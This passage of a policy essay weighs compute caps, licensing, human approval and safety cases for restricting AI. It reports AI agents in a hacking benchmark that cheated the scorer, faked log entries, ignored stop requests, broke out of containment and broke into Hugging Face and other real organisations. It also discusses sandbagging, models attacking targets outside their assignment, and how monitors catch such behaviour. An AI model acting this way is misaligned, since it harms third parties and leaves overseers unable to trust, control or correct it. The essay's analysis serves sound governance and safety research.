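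| UK transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁴ per year unacceptable; 10⁻⁶ acceptable |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | 10⁻⁹ per year unacceptable; 10⁻¹¹ acceptable |

Many regulators require risks between an upper and a lower limit to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing such a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

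By these standards, even the small term in the illustration looks bad. It assumed a 1% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, whereas the British transport limit rules out even a 0.01% chance of 1,000. The comparison is rough, because p covers all permitted AI and the British limit covers one kind of activity. Still, a risk with 100 expected deaths doesn't become acceptable because another risk has 80,000.

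It also matters whether a limit applies to each danger or to all of them together. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator who approved 1,000 systems, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, would accept a total yearly risk of about one in 1,000.

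Risk limits for events that kill 1,000 people are hard to extend to extinction. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the British figure of one in a million a year would become about one in eight trillion, which is too low for any test to confirm.

Russell has suggested a less extreme number. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would make developers show before release that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold, and that he thinks people might accept an extinction risk of one in 100 million. If he means a yearly risk and r is one in ten, the chance that the limit fails must stay below one in ten million. Catastrophe would then cause 80 expected deaths a year, close to the 100 from ordinary failures.

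Russell's comparisons with nuclear power need some care, although correcting them would still leave the estimated AI risks above the nuclear limits. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his claim that European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, while Koch gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million. Russell also told the summit that AI developers were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor fits risks of 10% to 50% compared with his figure of one in 100 million. Against the nuclear limit in the Mint article, those risks would be one to five million times too high. He also compares a yearly rate with estimates that have no stated period.

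Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve AI companies they studied stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it is unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gives a figure for harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still treat risk acceptance as an area with unresolved problems.

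Koessler and colleagues argue that a numerical risk threshold should not yet settle a decision, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a company that needs a low estimate has an incentive to produce one. They suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to test against. An avoidance plan could likewise set the largest tolerable q and then work out how low its limits must be, but none of the three plans does this.

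The aviation comparison also limits how far the requirement can fall. Aeroplanes don't threaten humanity with extinction, yet manufacturers must meet safety requirements before their planes may carry passengers. Russell makes this point in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, where he asks for a similar requirement for AI. A bounded harm may justify a less demanding proof of safety, but it is a weak reason to let the developer provide that proof after release.

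### Many systems failing together

The bounded-harm argument works best for one system at a time. But a company can sell copies of a single model to thousands of hospitals and banks, and all the copies share its faults. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each face a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a failure that kills ten people. The expected toll is one death a year whether the failures are independent or simultaneous. But simultaneous failures would kill 10,000 people in a single disaster, and probably more, because no hospital could send its patients to another.

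*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a slower version, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues also warn that AI with only human-level abilities could achieve things that people can't if it ran at much larger scale and speed. Many systems together could therefore exceed a capability limit set for each one.

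Regulators can respond in ways that don't involve alignment, by capping how much of a critical service depends on one model, requiring a fallback that works without AI, and making companies introduce updates in stages. These rules govern deployment, so a tier or licence based only on the model would not include them.

### Harm without a disaster

Some losses might never show up as a failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the police and the army. If AI did most of this work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed.

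Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. People could try to protect their incomes through redistribution, but that would make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on them. Meanwhile, firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that handed decisions to AI. This could happen during an economic boom, with no accident to prompt a correction. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible and even lead to extinction.

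If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the formula leaves out a serious risk, and the claim that people can correct the failures of weaker AI is too optimistic. But they argue that society can drift away from human interests even when every system works as its designers intended. Their objection therefore doesn't show that permitted systems need a stricter alignment requirement, and it counts against alignment-first plans too. They propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, and preventing AI from accumulating too much influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the drift.

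*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This gives avoidance plans an advantage, because a halt would interrupt that progress. How much this helps depends on where progress stops. Aguirre expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even without AGI. He cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs and collapse once it has taken over too much. A limit set below that point would leave most workers with some bargaining power, but one set just short of superintelligence would come too late to do so.

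### Do tools stay tools?

The case for a lower requirement depends on permitted AI remaining the kind of system that regulators approved. People have argued about this since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it for the user to follow, whereas an agent would carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could work like a tool, and that this might be much safer.

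Yudkowsky replied that a route is unusually easy to display, because the driver knows what matters about it. A plan for curing a disease might have far more consequences than anyone could read. To choose which ones to show, the program would need a good model of what people care about, and a user could still approve a plan without seeing what was wrong with it. On this view, a powerful enough tool brings back much of the alignment problem. The reply applies less to weaker AI, whose plans an expert can still follow, so both arguments are compatible with a lower requirement for modest tools.

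The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Requiring a person to approve every step makes a system slower and more expensive, so customers will prefer one that acts by itself. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computation. The problem applies to modest systems as much as to powerful ones, since a trading program that waits for human approval will lose money to one that trades without it.

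A law that bound every firm would remove some of this pressure, since no firm would lose customers by obeying it. But Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would give up some of the usefulness that made tools attractive. Regulators would also have to monitor what customers do with a tool after buying it, because turning it into an agent, as with System B, adds almost nothing to the training compute that a cap measures.

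## Would the permitted systems be weak enough?

The case for a lower requirement assumes that permitted AI is weak and will stay weak. Avoidance plans mostly try to ensure this by limiting computation. Whether that works depends on how capable a system developers can build under the limit, and on how much damage such a system can do. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on both, although nearly all the evidence about damage came from cybersecurity.

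### The caps and existing models

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the largest published estimate for any model. That is half of Aguirre's cap and 500 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The strongest closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Mythos 5, have no public estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether Aguirre's plan would have let anyone train them.

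If those models took less than 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap would not exclude any AI system in use at the end of 2026, so his tiers and safety cases would have to deal with all of them.

The treaty's limit looks much safer, but the 500-fold gap slightly overstates how much safer it is. Scher and colleagues point out that several nearly state-of-the-art models of 2025 were only slightly over the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴, or four and five times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they thought setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

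### How fast would a cap loosen?

A fixed cap on training computation permits more capable systems as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, so that the same capability takes 1/g of the computation, then after t years, where gᵗ = 500, a training run at the treaty's limit will achieve what takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Where the rate comes from | Years until the gap closes |
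|---|---|---|
| 3 | Historical average used in the treaty | 5.7 |
| 6 | Double the historical average | 3.5 |
| 16 | Low end of a later estimate by Scher | 2.2 |
| 60 | High end of the same estimate | 1.5 |

The first rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The gap would close in about four years if the halving time were 5 months, and in about ten years if it were 14 months.

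Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, published the much higher range in a blog post in December 2025. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included improvements made after the main training run, and asked how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match a level that somebody else has already reached. This is the right question for a cap, since the worry is that small models will catch up with today's large ones. But he described the analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes, and the range is very wide.

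The higher rates may also overstate progress under a treaty, because small models improve partly by learning from the output of larger ones. If nobody could train larger models, that source of improvement would gradually disappear. But progress isn't always steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would shrink the 500-fold gap to about 70-fold, possibly with little warning.

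This is why the treaty restricts research as well as training. For the 500-fold gap to last 20 years with the cap unchanged, algorithms could improve by no more than a factor of 1.36 a year. At that rate, the field would make a little over a quarter of a year's progress, by historical standards, each year. The restrictions would have to prevent most discoveries, though not all, in every country for two decades.

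The technical body could also lower the cap. If it divided the cap by three each year to keep up with the historical rate, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. The protein designer from the earlier comparison, System C, would be over the cap within eight months and would need an exception. Inspectors would also have to watch smaller clusters, as the treaty's threshold of 16 H100 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Lowering the cap is a reasonable response to a year or two of unexpected progress, but it can't replace the research restrictions for long.

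Scher and colleagues admit that models trained at their compute limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025, which is close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

Aguirre's plan has no comparable research restrictions, so it depends on officials lowering the caps in time. After five years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would match one trained with 2.4×10²⁹ FLOP by today's methods. Aguirre accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that better algorithms might make computation largely irrelevant. Regulators would then have to judge systems by their risks or capabilities. This would require good tests, and the events of 2026 showed that such tests are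 hard to run safely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. A developer needs such tests to make an inability argument. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products to find out what the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access.

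Instead, many of the agents found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

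About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block its use for hacking.

Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also check how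 they got each flag. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

The agents took full control of at least one Hugging Face server and obtained credentials for others. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

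METR's account has some limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

The case shows why it matters when a developer has to make its safety argument. The model mainly responsible was an internal one still being evaluated, so a rule requiring a safety case before deployment, like the one in Aguirre's second tier, might never have applied to it. ControlAI's prohibition on escaping a designated environment would have made the breakout illegal, but the rule would have been broken only once the model had escaped. The rule most likely to have helped is in Aguirre's third tier,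 which requires an authority to approve a safety and security plan before training starts, but he reserves that requirement for AGI.

### What is left of the inability argument?

Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their systems are too weak to do serious harm by hacking. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and acknowledges that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if nothing stops them. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that restricts what it can sell.

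The July attack also exposed faults in how developers measure weakness. One is that a system's test score can have little to do with what it can do outside the test. During the impossible tasks, the agents were breaking into a real company. If they had played fair, they would have scored zero, and a reviewer who saw only that score might have thought them harmless.

Developers also usually test one agent at a time, but METR believes that a group of agents it studied reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, and in the period METR studied they never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

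Longer reasoning also makes a model more capable, but it isn't counted in training compute. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident mainly used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. Scher and colleagues had already conceded that models that improve by thinking longer could weaken their plan.

Aguirre's second cap, on running speed, is meant to deal with this. If each agent needed eight H100s, as assumed earlier, all 1,200 together would have run at about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a tenth of the cap. The developer would have had to report them, but could legally have run ten times as many.

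#### Models that recognise a test

An inability argument also requires that the model performed as well as it could. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 50 of 100 test tasks. A model that could solve 70 but deliberately failed 30 of them would score 40, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Researchers call this sandbagging. A model can sandbag only if it can detect that it is being tested and has some reason to do badly.

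The July incident shows that models now have the skills needed for sandbagging, though it is not evidence of sandbagging itself, because the agents wanted to do well. They looked up how the test worked, formed a theory about what the scorer would reward and acted on it for days. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes METR found were all small and obvious trials. In every case METR saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. Their theory about the scorer was also wrong, which is mildly reassuring.

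Clymer and colleagues propose training the model on the test tasks, which should reveal hidden skill unless the model can also deliberately underperform during training. But training a model on hacking tasks makes it better at breaking into computers before anyone has shown that the test environment can contain it.

### Other breaches and tests

Companies other than OpenAI have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and Mythos 5 planted software that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also admitted that its AI broke into places it shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving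 across the major AI companies.

These cases mainly test whether safeguards work as the company assumes in its safety case. In Anthropic's evaluations they did not, because somebody had set up the tests incorrectly. An independent audit before the tests might have caught this ordinary engineering failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested something closer to alignment. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra hacking exercises in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to a September 2026 report by The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor containment can't explain this result, since nothing escaped and the test measured what the model would do. The newer and more capable model did worse, as Shah and colleagues would have feared. Still, this compares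 only two models, and customers use Astra with its filters on.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more favourable to the avoidance plans, but there is much less of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half of them could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Both groups attempted practical laboratory tasks related to work with viruses.

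The researchers found no significant benefit from the models. Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. An inability argument depends on results like this, which are better evidence than written test scores because they measure what people managed to do in the lab.

However, the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

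The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, or about models released since the summer of 2025. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. A regulator who relied on this trial would be setting the requirement for today's models using evidence about models more than a year older. This matters because, in the earlier illustration, the number of expected deaths depended more on whether a permitted system could help to start a pandemic than on almost anything else.

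### Misaligned or badly contained?

Someone who favours ordinary safety rules can explain the July breach without mentioning alignment. OpenAI ran powerful hacking agents with reduced safeguards and did not monitor them. It had software that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

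One of OpenAI's teams noticed a warning sign in late May, when it saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 American states blames a lack of safeguards and oversight. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general compared AI to cars and toys, which companies also may not test without proper protection. On this reading, regulators need to require better isolation, monitoring and emergency procedures, which are all familiar from other industries.

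OpenAI at first took much the same view, treating the attack mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it explains that it has since concluded that the models' misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks drove the intrusion. These strategies came partly from training. During a run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behavior.

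The agents' reasoning suggests that weak containment wasn't the only problem. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. A few agents refused to take part.

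The containment reading better explains why the agents got as far as they did, and OpenAI's present safeguards would probably have stopped this particular attack. But OpenAI's figures need some caution, because it improved its monitoring after the incident by teaching it to look for the same behaviour. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring with so many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one to find working credentials and share them with the rest.

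An incident on 20 September partly tested the improved safeguards. After OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California says in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that people took two more hours to intervene. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had made only 27 incidents public. No court has yet examined these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean that the agent attacked anyone. An automatic stop would have prevented the delay in September. But if the company learns of each gap only when an agent escapes through it, this way of improving safeguards works only while every escape is survivable.

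So far every system has been weak enough. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The article rightly notes that this is a personal judgement and that METR's investigation doesn't provide a rate for future disasters. The agents had access to far more than they used, but they were looking for clues about a test and had little interest in anything else on the servers. The damage was therefore small because of what the agents were trying to do, and an avoidance plan that relies on weak systems can't count on that.

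Developers need evidence about these systems' behaviour, at least where the systems can hack. A control argument could be enough without a full alignment argument, and would be acceptable under Aguirre's second tier. But developers can't skip both arguments by saying that the system is only a weak, permitted AI.

### Should the limits cover running a model too?

Scher and colleagues say that an AI able to cause a catastrophe just by running would need controls on its use. The July attack was nowhere near a catastrophe in their sense, but it shows what the treaty would miss. If the treaty had taken effect on 1 July 2026 and OpenAI had obeyed it, the company could no longer have trained models like those involved in the attack, but it could have kept running the ones it had. Inspectors at the data centre would have been looking for illegal training, and the agents' work would have looked like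 permitted use.

Their statement is therefore right, and its condition is closer to being met than it was in 2025, when they wrote it. Models that can break into a well-run technology company now exist, and the treaty would impose no safety requirements on them.

A safety requirement for permitted systems could build on existing measures. The treaty's inspectors can already order a large cluster switched off, and OpenAI's new internal rules suggest what inspectors might check. The company now monitors the reasoning of any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests, and it monitors Astra-class models whenever they use tools in any setting. After the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. At present, only OpenAI judges whether it has followed these rules.

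Such controls would work best against large groups of agents. At eight H100s each, 700 agents would need 5,600 chips, far too many to run outside a declared facility. The treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without supervision, enough for two such agents. Two agents would probably achieve much less than 700, but they could work unmonitored for months.

Published models widen this gap. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open ones that anyone can download, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Once a model's weights are public, governments can control how people run it only by monitoring small clusters and eventually ordinary computers, a level of monitoring that Scher and colleagues want to avoid. A treaty signed after that point could still stop people from training stronger systems, but it would do little to control the ones already in circulation.

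## Can licensing, human approval and liability make up for missing evidence of alignment?

Nobody can yet make a strong argument that an AI system is aligned, and the developers of the most capable models can no longer argue that their systems are too weak to do serious harm by hacking. Avoidance plans therefore rely on three measures that might work without either argument. Licensing lets a regulator stop a system before anyone uses it, human approval requires a person to agree to what the system does before it takes effect, and liability makes the developer pay for harm afterwards.

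### Licensing

Under a licensing regime the developer makes a safety case, and the regulator grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. This works only if the regulator can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

Nuclear regulators have done this for decades. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that an American developer needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it, so the regulator has to judge the design before there is a reactor to test. (Aaron Scher is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty.) The regulator can do so because the physics is known and there are long records of how parts fail. Suppose a cooling pump and a backup pump of a different design each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million times. The regulator can check each pump's failure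 rate against the records, then examine whether a flood or a power cut could disable both at once.

An AI developer could make a similar calculation, with a one-in-1,000 chance that alignment training fails and a one-in-1,000 chance that monitoring misses the failure. But no records would support either figure, and a model that could deceive its trainers might also deceive the monitors. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), a paper on AI in nuclear plants, predicts that it will be difficult to reach the certainty nuclear regulators demand with traditional safety cases.

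Testing can't easily supply the missing evidence. By a standard statistical rule, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one task in a million ends in disaster, a developer would need three million realistic tasks without a disaster. The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not hold for a model that recognises tests.

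#### What outside reviewers can find

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, tried to judge a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and some awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and that Gemini had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

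The reviewers found serious gaps in the safety case without knowing anything about Gemini's motives. It did not define severe harm or specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm takes much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers because ordinary controls failed to catch it. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. They blamed the state of the field more than DeepMind.

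Capable outsiders can therefore recognise a weak safety case, but a strong one is harder to recognise, because the reviewers don't think behavioural tests alone can justify a high-stakes decision about a model whose workings nobody can inspect. A regulator using their methods could often justify refusing a licence but could rarely justify granting one.

The review took about four person-months for a single round of comments. If regulators in 30 countries each did the same for one model, the first round would take ten person-years. Regulators could share the work, but they would also have to supply much of what companies leave out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

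*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that governments build their own capacity to evaluate models. It suggests offering developers free evaluations and an accreditation that would impress customers and insurers, and using AI to automate some of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits at four levels of rigour. From the second level up, auditors would have access for months and could interview staff. These measures would help with the workload and the conflict of interest, but auditors would still need a way to verify alignment.

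Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. In the past, a good safety case at least showed that its writers understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can now generate a coherent case that nobody understands. It proposes that the person making the decision show they can explain the argument, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and that they list what they do not understand. The researchers have designed such tests for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on anyone. The list might be the most useful part for a regulator, who could cite it to refuse approval without having to prove the system dangerous.

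#### Limits under the US constitution

An American licensing law would have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that people write to train models, because programmers also use them to communicate with each other. They do not expect protection for the weights, which nobody reads. They do expect it for text that people produce with a model. If courts agree, a licence could count as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens, and the law would need four safeguards:

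- clear standards for approval and refusal;
- a prompt decision;
- the possibility of review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with the basic idea of a safety case, which is that the developer must prove its system is safe. If the government had to prove the danger instead, missing evidence about alignment would help the developer.

Mark and Scher argue that the safeguards are unnecessary if a court accepts that the rule is neutral about the content of speech and regulates only its time, place and manner. The government would then have to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Tests for power-seeking or deception might count as content-neutral, because they concern what a system does. A test for bioweapon instructions depends on what the text says, so a court might require the rule to be narrowly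 drawn and to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

Restrictions on research face a harder legal test. To stop researchers from publishing, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher found only one case where a court directly considered a ban on publishing research that is automatically classed as secret. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. MIRI's treaty, which depends on research restrictions, might therefore have more trouble in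 an American court than Aguirre's licences. Either scheme would need new legislation from Congress.

#### Who would hold the licences?

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of fast.ai, thinks licensing could do more harm than the systems it restrains. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than they can make a pen that nobody could misuse. Regulators would therefore let the public use only a restricted service, while a few companies kept the full model. New firms would need permission to compete with them, and the established firms would have a strong incentive to influence the licensing board. Howard would regulate uses instead, because he thinks a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

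The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before the main model involved had been released. Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it, but then his approach has to cover what developers do inside their own companies, and it starts to look more like licensing.

His objection also seems weaker against avoidance plans than against licences for ever more capable AI. He fears that a few people will have private access to the most powerful technology in history. Avoidance plans cap capability for licence holders too, which limits how far they can get ahead of everyone else. The cap doesn't stop them from making monopoly profits or lobbying the regulator.

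Aguirre accepts that power concentration is a real problem but doubts that publishing models would solve it. Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems, although open alternatives exist. He suggests publicly owned AI, public shareholdings in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. A government could easily adopt the licences without any of these measures.

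A competent licensing authority can catch a missing test, an off-switch that nobody has tried, or an argument that depends on an undefined term, all without knowing the system's goals. But if a misaligned model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the authority will see the same evidence as it would for an aligned one.

### Human approval

*Keep the Future Human* sets two conditions for human control. People must be closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. To the extent that the system acts autonomously, a numerical guarantee must limit what it can do.

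The best support for such a guarantee would be a mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, for example that a person can shut the program down. Aguirre hopes that AI will help them do the same for much larger programs, including the software that surrounds a model, and eventually for AI itself, though he calls this programme very ambitious. A proof that a model can't send data outside its container would hold even if the model were misaligned, so it could partly replace evidence of alignment. But a proof covers only what someone has stated formally. It could show that an off-switch works, but it couldn't show that the model won't talk people out of using it.

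In early 2025 he thought that most AI systems already met his first condition. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes a version of it law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, although these duties have not yet taken effect. A provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions), override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

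Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that Article 14 doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It also sets no minimum number of errors that overseers must catch. Two overseers who both trust the AI system could confirm the same mistake.

#### Do people catch the errors?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured the bias by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the most experienced specialists, looking at one image at a time, followed wrong suggestions about half the time.

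Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm, who then takes the blame. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

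This is a serious problem for an avoidance plan. If a regulator accepts a lower standard for a system because a person approves its actions, and that person rarely catches errors, the approval rule makes people less safe. Green's remedy is a reasonable reply. A developer who relies on human approval could plant known errors in the system's outputs and report how many the approvers find.

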